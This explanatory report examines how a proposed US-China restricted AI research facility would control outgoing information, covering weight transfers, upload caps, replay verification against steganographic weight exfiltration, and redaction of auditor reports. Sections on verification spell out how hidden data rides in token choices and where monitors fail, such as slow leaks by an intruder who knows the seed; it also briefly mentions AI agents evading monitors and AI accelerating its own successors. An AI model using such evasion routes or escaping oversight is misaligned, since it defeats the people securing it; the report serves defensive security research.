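# Controlling what leaves a restricted AI research facility, and how auditors can check it

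## What is a restricted AI research facility, and why control what leaves it?

A restricted AI research facility is a proposed type of site for developing the most advanced artificial intelligence. Researchers and their computers sit together behind one security boundary, which is both physical (walls, guards, searches at the gate) and digital (few or no connections to outside networks). Auditors, whom the site's operator does not appoint, also work there. In the most developed version of the idea, they come from the governments of the United States and China, which do not trust each other. Any information may enter the facility, but everything that leaves must go through one of a few approved routes.

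Nobody has built a restricted AI research facility. The fullest description comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a long scenario the nonprofit released in July 2026. *AI 2040* considers several arrangements for research secrets, including one it calls filtered transparency. Under this arrangement, three things may leave the facility: partly redacted reports on the work inside, in a form both governments approve; trained models, which go to the computers that serve the public; and the researchers themselves, when they go home. Controlling what leaves is difficult largely because the secrets worth stealing take two very different forms.

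### Weights and insights

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the system performs well. They are stored in a very large file, and anyone who copies the file has the model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a thief can run the model, fine-tune it (train it a little further for another purpose) and profit from it without doing any research.

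Brass-Gershovich and colleagues focus on the other kind of secret, algorithmic insights, which are the "techniques, methods, or design know-how" that make AI systems better or cheaper. Some apply before or during the main training run, such as a new architecture or a better way of cleaning data. Others improve a model after that run at low cost. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers steer further training. Still others make a finished model faster or more capable in use. According to figures the paper cites, between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of language model performance about every eight months. The same chips could therefore do roughly three times as much each year as the year before.

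Model weights are stored in files, so a defender can keep them on a few servers, ban them from laptops and limit the bandwidth of outgoing connections. Insights, however, are spread across code, documents, chat messages, screens and people's memories. Some run to tens of thousands of lines of code, which gives them a little protection, but valuable insights can also be tiny. Experts at the workshop behind the RAND study remarked that the central idea of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

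A limit on outgoing data slows the theft of model weights far more than the theft of research ideas. For one of its regimes, the AI Futures Project suggests a ceiling of about one megabyte per second on all data leaving a research site. At that rate, a weights file of, say, two terabytes would take 23 days to send, even if nothing else used the line. A five-kilobyte note describing a training trick would take five milliseconds, and a researcher could also memorise the trick and leave with it without sending any data.

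The two kinds of secret are also useful to different thieves. Anyone with enough hardware can run stolen weights, but they are a single model that becomes outdated. Using a stolen insight requires the chips, data and engineers to train a model, but the insight then improves every model the thief trains. Reinforcement learning from human feedback would have been such an insight for anyone who obtained it before it was published. A state with a hidden stock of chips therefore stands to gain far more from insights than a criminal gang does, unless the gang can sell them.

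Weights can reveal some of the methods that produced them, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat protection for insights as an addition to protection for weights, never as a substitute. Their findings rest mostly on the judgement of 20 experts, whom they consulted around a workshop in May 2025, and on published cases. This is reasonable evidence for the experts' ranking of threats, which puts human sources first, but weak evidence for any precise figure.

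### Where models are made and where they run

Although weights are so valuable, the proposal would not lock them up for good, because it aims to let the public go on using frontier AI. It describes direct use of a model as perhaps the most important form of transparency, worth more than summaries of how the model performed in tests.

Filtered transparency therefore separates two kinds of site. A research datacenter can train models and run experiments, which is all that producing new weights requires. An inference datacenter only runs finished models from an approved list, for chatbot users, software agents, robots and so on. Anyone may send it any request, but only verified outputs of the model may come back, and the weights stay inside. Researchers work only at research datacenters, where the controls are tightest, and a high-capacity channel carries approved weights from there to the inference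 datacenters.

Research datacenters are more dangerous than inference datacenters. AI systems inside them could take over AI research and speed up the development of their own successors, a runaway process known as an intelligence explosion. The plan would therefore keep any AI that works on AI research inside the research datacenter, under special controls.

### Earlier plans for a secured project

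Proposals to confine frontier AI development to restricted facilities predate *AI 2040*, and at first they had little to do with mutual inspection. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually understood as AI that matches people across all cognitive work. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how to make development less dangerous if Washington does centralise it. Its proposals include a board with legal power to block new training runs, a specialised internal audit, and a duty on technical teams to report upwards at fixed intervals and whenever computing power grows by a set amount. Oversight would be American, though one team would develop ways to verify a future international agreement.

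*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives inspection a larger role. It discusses both a US-led project among allies and audits of data centres. Auditors would check chips for tampering and compare their findings with the companies' usage reports, so that nobody could do a large training run unnoticed.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) offers a draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the international satellite organisation. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and several countries important to chip manufacture, and the United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes. Half the project's datacenters would be outside the United States. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and two thirds of the founders would have to consent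 before the weights could be decrypted. The design shares custody among allies and would work without Chinese inspectors, though China might join later. Its author describes the note as work in progress that is almost certainly wrong in its specifics.

Another approach is to forgo the project. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China limit the scale of AI training and halt dangerous research, with verification to make up for the lack of trust.

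*AI 2040* combines a US-China deal with continued research. Axios' *First look* (9 July 2026) described the aim as delaying superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. *AI 2040* calls this course "Plan A" because it is a recommendation, and AI Futures Project stresses that it is not a prediction. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, argues in *Introducing Plan A* that neither country will slow down unless it can catch the other cheating. Under the plan, the two governments therefore take joint control of the supply of new chips, track down the existing ones and move them all into datacenters that both sides may audit. Each country's auditors would work inside the other's research sites, so there must be rules on what anyone, including the auditors, may take out of those sites.

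### Filtered transparency and the three alternatives

The AI Futures Project found four regimes that meet its three conditions. Each government must be able to verify the deal without trusting the other, model weights must be safe from theft by states, and consumers must keep access to frontier models.

Filtered transparency is a middle course between full openness and a sealed site. Auditors inside the boundary see enough to verify the agreement and judge safety, and they write reports on current capabilities and the safety of systems under development. Redacted versions can go to the public, and the amount redacted determines how close the regime comes to either extreme. The group expects researchers who come and go to be the main source of leaks.

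Under total research transparency, nearly all frontier research, including code and documentation, would become public, but the weights, much of the training data and a little other sensitive material would stay inside. Members of the public could buy computing time in the research datacenters and run experiments there with the same access as company staff.

Under algorithmic security, the facility can send weights to the inference datacenters, but researchers and auditors must stay on site and cannot send any information out. Governments must then rely on the auditors they sent, because people outside receive too little information to judge the work.

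The fourth regime bans AI research that needs large amounts of computing power, including the training of new models. Inspectors could enforce the ban through declarations and visits, without seeing anyone's algorithms, much as they would under the kind of agreement Scher and colleagues propose.

The group recommends total research transparency over filtered transparency. A commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *total research transparency would be nice*, calls total transparency the "beating heart" of the scheme.

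### Two dangers that pull against each other

The choice between these regimes turns largely on which of two failures looks worse, a successful covert project or bad regulation.

Leaks help the covert project. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander reports an estimate that the two governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. A cheating state might hide the other 1.5 per cent, and the group estimates that it would then need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. That timeline depends on how much leaks. Stolen weights would give the state a strong model at once. At the historical rate of progress, a year's worth of stolen algorithmic insights would let each hidden chip do the work of about three. The gain should be smaller under the plan, because the two governments would deliberately slow algorithmic progress, leaving less to steal.

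Secrecy also makes it harder to regulate AI well. Somebody has to decide which capabilities are too dangerous to build, which algorithms to permit, and whether a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) holds up. If only insiders may see the evidence, officials must take advice from the companies they regulate, which have a large stake in the answer. One risk is honest error, because a small circle of researchers can share a false assumption that an outsider would have spotted. Another is regulatory capture. The AI Futures Project imagines American companies training a political bias into their models while the government's auditors miss it, or notice but don't object because they share the bias. Chinese auditors might catch it, or they might also miss it because they are focused on other things.

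Critics have argued that this trade-off allows too little secrecy. In the discussion beneath the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter called for security clearances and criminal penalties to stop advanced AI knowledge from spreading, and saw the resulting slowdown as most of the benefit. One of the scenario's authors replied that such restrictions would probably harm public understanding of AI risks and safety cases. Another participant raised what seems the harder problem. If Chinese officials are stationed in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones, both governments learn of any breakthrough, and each could exploit it in secret.

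That last objection applies fully to filtered transparency. Redaction can keep an insight from criminals, small states and rival companies, but not from the two governments most capable of running a covert project if their own auditors have already seen it. The rules for auditors therefore matter at least as much as the rules for published reports.

### How strong the boundary would have to be

RAND, an American policy research organisation, grades defences on five levels according to the attacker each should stop. Level 1 should stop an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000, and level 2 a competent professional with several weeks and $10,000. Level 3 is for insiders and for criminal syndicates, which RAND models as ten experienced people with $1 million. Level 4 should stop most standard operations by leading state services, on the scale of 100 specialists working for a year with $10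 million. Level 5 is for attacks by 1,000 people with skills years ahead of anything public, who have years to work and up to $1 billion. RAND is more cautious about this last level, saying that a level 4 system "can likely thwart" its attackers but that a level 5 system "could plausibly be claimed to" do so.

The scale comes from a 2024 report on securing model weights. Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote that report, lists 38 distinct lines of attack in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 for insights and keep the same five classes of attacker. Their level 5 for insights includes living quarters on site and limits on travel. Filtered transparency lets researchers go home, so it cannot meet that level; the AI Futures Project claims only partial security for insights and guesses, very roughly, that 47 per cent of algorithmic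 progress would leak.

Even the protection of weights is far from complete. In July 2025, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* stated that no AI company met level 3. The most detailed design for the top level is a preliminary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which describes a network with no outside connections and, within it, separate enclaves for the weights. The task force behind the draft hopes to make this level achievable by 2028 or 2029, but has not settled whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (Nevo) proposes a national programme to reach the top level, and the think tank IFP wants US agencies to agree guidelines for protecting weights and prototype them in a government facility.

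Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, also conclude that AI companies face state threats that no single firm can handle. Several of them work for Irregular, which sells security assessments and, as they disclose, could profit from their recommendations. However, the SL5 draft takes a similar position on staff vetting. All these designs aim to keep hostile states out, but a filtered transparency site would have to do that while letting a hostile state's auditors work inside.

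The nearest current practice is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works within an AI company with access close to an employee's. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an evaluation nonprofit, access to internal models. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommended in September that developers start hosting such assessments at once. In October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team. Its reasoning is similar to that of filtered transparency, in that the company cannot publish everything that bears on safety, so outsiders will examine it and publish their conclusions. OpenAI engaged four assessors in November, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that the terms fall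 short of the employee-level access its chief executive had pledged. These evaluators come from nonprofits and private firms invited by the companies, and none represents a rival government.

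## How can model weights be sent out for use without being stolen?

Under filtered transparency, the public is promised access to frontier models, so the research datacenter has to send the weights of finished models to the inference datacenters, which answer users' requests. The research datacenter could in principle answer these requests itself, but then a constant stream of answers to strangers would cross the boundary that protects the research.

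Companies already send weights to many places. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post criticising the company's record under its own safety policy, infers from the regions where Claude is available that its weights are in many Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres. Under the plan, companies could still distribute weights, but only for approved models and to licensed sites.

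### From approval to the first answer

The AI Futures Project only outlines this route, from the list of approved models to the verified outputs. Ordinary security practice and recent research on verification supply much of the missing detail.

Approval has to cover an exact file. The list would name both the weights and the inference code (the software that runs them), because the same weights could do quite different work under different software. Fine-tuning an approved model would produce new weights, which would presumably need a new approval.

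The file then travels to the inference datacenter. A channel that can carry a whole model could be used to get around any limit on outgoing data, so it has to be separate from the site's other connections and lead only to that datacenter. It also has to be fast. At 10 gigabits per second, a one-terabyte file takes a little over 13 minutes. Anthropic lists two-party authorisation, under which no single employee can approve a sensitive action, among its recent security improvements. A site under joint inspection could require one approval from each government.

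The receiving site must check that the file it received is the approved one. It can do this with little computation by using a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a program computes from the whole file. Changing even one weight produces a different string. If both governments record the hash when they approve the model, staff and auditors at the inference datacenter can recompute it and compare the two.

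A matching hash shows that the right file arrived, but not which model the chips are running a week later or whether an intruder has altered the software that picks the words of each answer. Someone has to check the outputs to find that out, which is difficult.

### Which uses run where

Only some approved models would go to an inference datacenter. The AI Futures Project sorts uses into three tiers of risk. It proposed these tiers for total research transparency, but filtered transparency has the same two kinds of site.

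The extreme tier is AI that does AI research. It stays inside the research datacenter because it needs direct access to the computers there, and it runs on machines that auditors have verified can only do inference.

The high-risk tier covers AI that builds things in dangerous fields, such as robots, AI chips or chip-making equipment. It also covers AI that helps with dangerous research, such as work relevant to engineered pandemics. These systems run in inference datacenters, but the operator must keep a full record of what they do.

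All other uses are lower risk, including chatbots and most business use in medicine, law or architecture. For these, the operator may offer zero data retention, meaning it keeps no record of the conversation. The models still refuse harmful requests, and filters still look for misuse. For frontier models, the operator would still have to keep some records.

Guards would physically carry all the high-risk records, and some of the lower-risk ones that operators have kept, back to the research datacenters, where safety researchers can study how the models behaved in real use. This puts no weights at risk, because these records only enter the site. However, it brings users' conversations into a place where two governments have auditors, which some customers, especially companies in sensitive industries, may not like.

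### What an upload cap protects

The simplest defence against theft is to limit how much data can leave a site, whatever the data contain. Greenblatt's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) points out that such a limit is relatively simple to enforce and would hold even if an attacker had completely taken over the servers. The defender does not have to guess the method of attack. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) notes that if only 10 gigabytes leave a datacenter, nobody can have stolen more than that. Anthropic already uses bandwidth controls of this kind to protect its weights from non-state attackers.

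The AI Futures Project's figure of about one megabyte per second is for its design for total research transparency, in which members of the public could request almost anything in the research site's records and would bid for the outgoing bandwidth in a continuous auction. A filtered site could probably manage with a much lower cap, because its only digital exports apart from the weights are reports.

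A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up one terabyte. With outgoing data capped at one megabyte per second, sending it out would take about 11.6 days, while a 10-kilobyte description of a training method would take a hundredth of a second. The cap therefore protects weights but not algorithmic insights. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank IAPS, draws the same distinction.

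The 11.6-day figure assumes that the thief has the whole line and nobody notices that legitimate traffic has stopped. A thief who could use only 1 per cent of the line without attracting attention would need more than three years. But if ten sites hold the same weights and each has its own cap, the defender has to add the ten caps together. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) stresses that compression shrinks the file, so a cap delays theft for less time than the full size suggests.

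Outgoing data is harder to cap at inference datacenters because their purpose is to send data out. Greenblatt's proposal assumes that a company's most capable model normally sends out an amount of data comparable to the size of its weights. If the normal flow is much larger, the limit has to be too loose to protect the weights. A service that sends out a terabyte of text a day averages 11.6 megabytes per second, more than ten times the plan's cap for a research site. An attacker in full control of that flow could steal a one-terabyte model in a day. A service that generates video would need an even looser limit.

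*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests tightening the limit by compressing answers before they leave. Text compresses extremely well and weights generally do not, so an operator can serve the same customers under a lower limit. The paper also sketches an arrangement in which a weaker model writes the full text and puts questions to the most capable model, which sends out only very short answers. The most capable model's weights would then be under the tightest limit.

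### Hidden data and the replay of outputs

Even under a cap, answers can contain hidden stolen data. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and several choices for the next token would usually read naturally. An intruder who controls the server could use those choices to encode pieces of the weights, a practice known as steganography. Written reports from a research site carry a similar risk, but model outputs are easier to check because the defender can run the same model on the same request on a trusted computer to find out what it should have written.

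Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) used this advantage to build a working scheme in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. The server that handles customers' requests logs every input and output, the versions of the model and code, and the seed, which is the number that determines the software's random choices. A separate verification server reruns a random selection of the logged requests with trusted software. If its answers differ from the logged ones by more than chance would explain, the security team investigates.

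Checking an answer takes less hardware time than generating it. The verification server already has the full text and can process it in one pass, while the original server had to produce the tokens one after another. For short texts, checking typically uses the hardware three to five times more efficiently.

The seed matters because it removes most of the freedom in which an intruder could hide data. In one common method, the model gives each candidate token i a score ℓᵢ, the software adds a random number gᵢ that depends on the seed, and the token with the highest total wins:

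chosen token = the i with the largest ℓᵢ/T + gᵢ

The temperature, T, sets how much the randomness affects the choice of token. The answer still looks random to a reader, but a verifier who knows the seed should find exactly one correct token at each position.

### Why an honest rerun can differ

An honest server sometimes produces a different token from the verifier's. Computers round after each step of a calculation, so the order of the steps can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1.004 down to 1.00 twice and ends with 1.00. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 1.008, which rounds up to 1.01. AI chips add huge numbers of products in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip, the software and how many requests the server is handling together. The resulting differences are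 usually too small to matter. But when two tokens have almost the same score, they can change which one is chosen, and all the text after that point may then differ.

The verifier therefore estimates how plausible each mismatch is. Rinberg and colleagues treat the rounding differences as small random noise and estimate the probability that such noise would have caused the served token to be chosen under the recorded seed. They call this the fixed-seed sampling likelihood. It is high for a token that was nearly chosen in the rerun and close to zero for one that was far from being chosen. The verifier flags any token that scores below a set threshold.

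The threshold also limits how much data an intruder can hide. If the verifier would accept n different tokens at some position, the choice among them can carry at most log₂ n bits. That is zero bits for one acceptable token, one bit for two, and 17 bits for a free choice from a vocabulary of about 130,000. In the paper's experiments, rounding left the outcome open for only about 2 per cent of tokens. The sum of the limits for all the tokens is the most data the intruder can hide, however cleverly it is encoded.

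On one model with 30 billion parameters, about 0.1 per cent of honestly generated tokens still got the worst possible score. Rinberg and colleagues added a second test, which checks whether the token was among the model's top few candidates before any randomness was applied. A token with a good score counts as safe. A token with a poor score counts as suspicious if it was among those candidates and dangerous if it was not. With a cut-off at the top eight, a suspicious token can carry at most three bits.

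The scheme was tested on four open models with between 3 billion and 30 billion parameters, using 500 real user prompts and answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the upper limit on hidden data was less than 0.5 per cent of what an unchecked server could send, so a theft would take at least 200 times as long. Stealing a one-terabyte model from a service that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

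The false-alarm rate is unclear. The abstract gives a rate below 0.01, but the list of contributions gives 0.01 per cent, which is a hundred times lower. If the rate applies to single tokens, as the classification does, a 500-token answer would produce about five false alarms at the first rate. At the second, one such answer in twenty would produce a false alarm, which an operator could probably tolerate.

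The result also assumes that nobody has compromised the verification server, that intruders cannot alter the logs or predict which answers the verifier will pick, and that they have no other way to get the weights out, such as signalling through the timing of messages or carrying off a disk. The scheme covers tampering with the software that runs the model, but would not catch a model that normally revealed its own weights. It also detects theft without preventing it, although an operator could withhold each answer until it passes the check and regenerate it if it fails.

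A 200-day delay protects more when models go out of date quickly. At today's pace of AI development, a thief who waited that long would get a model well behind the frontier. Under the slower pace that the AI Futures Project wants, a stolen model would keep its value for longer, so the same delay would protect less.

### Adding up weak evidence

One odd token is weak evidence of theft, and Rinberg and colleagues leave each operator to decide how to combine suspicion across many tokens and users. This is difficult because even a test that rarely gives a false alarm will eventually give one if a monitor repeats it after every answer for years. If the operator raises the threshold to avoid this, a patient thief can stay under it.

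*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) describes a test designed for continuous use. "Anytime-valid" means that the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit, however long the monitor runs and whenever somebody checks it.

The test first needs a baseline. On a trusted server, the operator measures how often an honest response contains a mismatch that rounding would struggle to explain, because the winning token was well ahead of the runner-up. From this the operator takes a cautious upper estimate of the honest rate, q. The monitor then keeps a running score that starts at 1. After each response, it multiplies the score by

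1 + λ(A − q)

where A is 1 if the response contains such a mismatch and 0 if it doesn't. The weight λ depends only on earlier responses, and it stays at zero until they show more mismatches than q.

Suppose q is 5 per cent and λ is 10, the highest value the rules allow for that q. A response with a mismatch multiplies the score by 10.5, and a clean one halves it. On honest traffic the average multiplier is 1, since 0.05 × 10.5 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 1. If mismatches come more often than they should, the score grows. By a theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939, a positive score that does not tend to grow has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200. The alarm sounds at 200, so the lifetime risk of a false alarm is at most 0.5 per cent, and the paper allows another 0.5 per cent for the chance that the baseline was wrong. The full monitor averages seven such scores, each for a different severity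 of mismatch.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the monitor on four open models, using 1,000 simulated streams of 250 responses each. It raised the alarm in every stream when the intruder did not know the seed, and never on honest traffic. The table gives the amount of honest noise and the speed of detection for each model.

| Model | Honest tokens that differ on replay | Honest responses with at least one difference | Median responses before the alarm |
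|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 41.2% | 6 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 87.2% | 10 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 79.2% | 9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 74.8% | 14 |

Simply counting mismatches would fail because, on three of the four models, about three quarters or more of honest responses contain at least one (see the middle columns). The team also tried an alarm that went off at the first token in Rinberg and colleagues' "dangerous" class. It went off in every honest stream and missed this intruder entirely. The comparison is a little harsh, since the earlier paper never proposed using the class that way, but it shows that a method can score well on single tokens without yet providing a usable alarm.

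The monitor was less consistent against an intruder who knew the seed and leaked slowly, and on some models it raised no alarm within 250 responses. Operators therefore have reason to guard the seeds as well as the weights. They would also need a new baseline whenever they changed the model, the serving software or the mix of requests, because the guarantee holds only while honest traffic looks the way it did during calibration.

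Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues think a leak of a few hundredths of a bit per token could be too slow for stealing a whole model, but accept that small secrets could still be stolen. The earlier scheme has the same weakness. Half a per cent of a terabyte a day is 58 kilobytes per second, enough to send a 10-kilobyte description of a method in under a fifth of a second. This is a strong reason to keep research notes, training code and experimental results out of the inference datacenters, as the two-site design does.

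### Removing the noise altogether

Both of these schemes tolerate rounding differences and try to limit what can be hidden in them. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that the differences are mostly predictable, so a verifier can demand an exact match. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also published the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

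Cankaya distinguishes two causes of varying results that look alike from outside. Sometimes a chip adds numbers in whatever order they arrive, so the result varies from run to run. Much more often, the order is fixed but depends on conditions that the verifier doesn't know. In tests with unmodified inference software on NVIDIA chips, repeated runs gave bit-for-bit identical results when those conditions were the same. The real exceptions all came from particular routines for handling weights in compressed integer formats, and for one model, switching to a different routine removed the problem.

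An operator would have to record five things: the type of chip, the exact weights in the format used, the way the work is split between chips, the versions of all the software, and the batch size, which is the number of requests the server processed together at each step. The first four rarely change while a service is running. The batch size changes constantly, but recording it usually adds only one whole number per step to the log.

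The verifier does not need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates every rounding step of four types of NVIDIA chip. It exactly reproduced the intermediate results of one major component of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, for all four types. For the more complicated attention component, it matched all 71 million values at a sequence length of 4,000 tokens.

With an exact match, the check becomes pass or fail, and an intruder cannot blame rounding for a discrepancy in a checked answer. It can also reveal other kinds of cheating. Rounding depends on the hardware, the software and the batch size, so the last digits of a server's results could show that it secretly ran altered software or processed undeclared work alongside its users' requests. Earlier methods achieved consistency by forcing the chips to add in a fixed order. This reduced output by about 20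 per cent in one well-known version, although the Chinese developer DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for its own.

Rerunning every answer this way would be hopelessly slow, so the verifier takes a random sample. If a fraction p of the records is false and the verifier checks k of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For a given share of false records, the chance of finding one depends on the size of the sample, not on the total number of records. If one record in a thousand is false, a sample of 3,200 has a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one. Cankaya estimates that checking such a sample every day would take about three current server processors at typical text lengths, and that a sample ten times as large with very long texts would take about 275 processors. Both figures probably need to be multiplied by at least ten because the imitation is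 slow. Even then, the cost is small for an industry that spends billions on chips.

Sampling works well against bulk theft. On a service that sends out a terabyte a day, a thief who tampered with one answer in a thousand could smuggle out about a gigabyte a day. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model would take nearly three years, with a 96 per cent chance of detection each day. But sampling would almost certainly miss a thief who needed to alter only a few answers.

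The work covers only inference on NVIDIA chips. Cankaya expects training to be harder because it uses more of the operations whose results really do vary. The imitation program also handles only dense models, which use every part for every token, while most frontier models are mixtures of experts, which use only a few parts at a time. Mixture-of-experts models did give identical results on repeated runs, with one exception that Cankaya traced to an integer format, and the program seems to need no new kinds of arithmetic to cover them.

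### Who runs the checks

Someone has to own the computer that reruns the answers, and that computer needs the weights, the software and users' conversations. In a US-China arrangement, neither government would want the other to own it.

MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from June 2026, tries to get round this problem by separating the collection of evidence from its examination. Taps on the network cables record the traffic. In *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, the operator keeps these records and the verifier receives only signed hashes of them. Later the verifier picks some records at random, and the operator must enter them into a sealed environment that outputs only an answer in an agreed form. The hashes prevent the operator from changing a record after learning that the verifier has chosen it. The same set-up could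 check that a site runs only models on the approved list.

MIRI's fallback is the zero-knowledge proof, a way to prove mathematically, without revealing the secret inputs, that a calculation was done correctly. Such proofs would avoid the problem of trust, but Rinberg and colleagues put the time needed at hundreds to thousands of seconds per token, even for models the size of the older LLaMA-2.

Replay is also hard to combine with zero data retention. A verifier cannot rerun a deleted conversation, so the operator would have to keep each one at least until the random selection was over. Most customers might accept a short delay before deletion, but this would not strictly be zero retention.

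None of this is ready for use between rivals. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the plan's monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes two projects under way in 2026. Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with plausibility scoring on a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site where a government-funded team attacks the verification equipment and publishes the results, including failures. The test site may prove more informative than the pilot, because most of the numbers published so far come from researchers testing their own defences on fairly small open models.

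### What the weights and the answers give away

Even a perfectly secure transfer takes some research secrets out of the research datacenter. Anyone who can open a weights file can see the model's architecture, including the number of layers, their sizes and how they connect, and the inference code shows how the pieces work together. The file reveals much less about the training data, the order of training or the experiments that failed. Staff at an inference datacenter who could inspect the weights would learn some algorithmic insights, and so would a thief who stole the file. To limit this, the plan could keep the weights encrypted in storage and allow very few people near the machines that decrypt them.

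A developer can also copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training a new model on the original's answers. Upload caps and replay would not stop this, since each answer is exactly what the approved model should have produced. IFP wants Congress and several US agencies to help companies counter hostile distillation of American models. To do so, companies have to monitor who is asking and how much, for instance through identity checks and limits on each customer. These measures are hard to reconcile with the wide public access that was the reason for sending the weights out.

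## What may the facility report, and how much is redacted?

The public could use the facility's finished models but would learn about unfinished ones only from the auditors' written reports. The AI Futures Project expects the reports to cover capabilities and any architectural features that affect safety, but does not mention incidents, such as an AI agent evading its monitors. A regulator would want to know about incidents before almost anything else, so a working scheme would presumably add them to the reports.

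### From the auditors' draft to a public text

The proposal describes this channel in only a few sentences, which imply two rounds of redaction. The auditors write a full report inside the security boundary, and both governments agree on what to redact before any copy leaves. The governments may then redact more and publish the result.

Since both must approve, each has a veto. Suppose the Chinese auditors want to report that an American company's monitoring was down for a week, and the American reviewers refuse. The proposal has no rule for this. If nothing can leave until both agree, the government that wants to withhold the text wins every dispute. If the text goes out automatically after a deadline, a real secret could get out before a government's reviewers finish checking it.

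A treaty could reduce both problems by making the governments approve each item separately. Undisputed items would leave on time, and a marked gap would show readers which government had blocked an item. This would not help if both governments wanted to hide the same thing, because neither would object to leaving it out.

The proposal also sets no time limit. Existing deadlines for reporting incidents to regulators give some idea of what is workable. California's frontier AI law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which rewrote that state's RAISE Act, will give them 72 hours. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which makers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) can sign, gives signatories two days if a model seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure,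 and five for a serious security breach such as the theft of weights.

Those reports go to officials in confidence, so nobody has to negotiate a public wording. The Code's closest rule on publication covers outside evaluators who test a released model. A company normally cannot delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days after it learns of them. That six-week limit seems reasonable for an ordinary capability report from a restricted facility, but it is far too long for an ongoing incident.

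The proposal also does not say whether anyone could appeal against a redaction. In the United States, members of the public can appeal a refusal to release classified material to a panel drawn from several agencies. The panel has released additional text in most of the documents it has decided, which suggests that the first reviewer often cuts too much. A joint US-China panel would need a tie-breaking vote that neither government controlled, and it seems unlikely that either would accept that for its most valuable secrets. They might accept it for a narrower question, such as whether a blocked passage contains any technical secret.

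### What decides how much to cut

A redaction level is how much of a report the reviewers remove before it reaches a given audience, so the same report can exist in several versions. The AI Futures Project considers an audience between the auditors and the general public, a group of academics and rival companies who would see the evidence without publishing it. Rival companies have the skill to spot a competitor's recklessness and a motive to report it. However, they also share an interest in avoiding industry-wide rules, and the government would choose the group's members.

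Anyone can read a public version, including the staff of any covert project. Reviewers therefore have to judge it by what the most capable hostile reader could do with it, even if it is meant for legislators and journalists.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose formally classifying data from level 3 upwards, but leave each organisation to judge which insights deserve that protection. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) offers some evidence on this point, citing an analysis of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of them took less computing capacity to develop than eight NVIDIA H100 chips provide. A covert project could easily hide that many chips and use them to test ideas from published reports.

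But Scher also notes that many ideas that work well on a few chips fail in large training runs. A covert project that cannot do a large run would therefore benefit just from learning whether a method worked at full scale. A reviewer who deletes a formula but leaves in the result still reveals useful information.

Reviewers also have to consider what outsiders already know. Removing a fact that anyone can find in a journal protects nothing, and an alert reader may infer from the redaction that the published version is correct. Reviewers must weigh each redaction against what outsiders need to test a safety case. Outsiders can check an argument only if they can see its premises, so each cut to the evidence means they must take more of the argument on trust.

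### How nuclear classifiers draw the line

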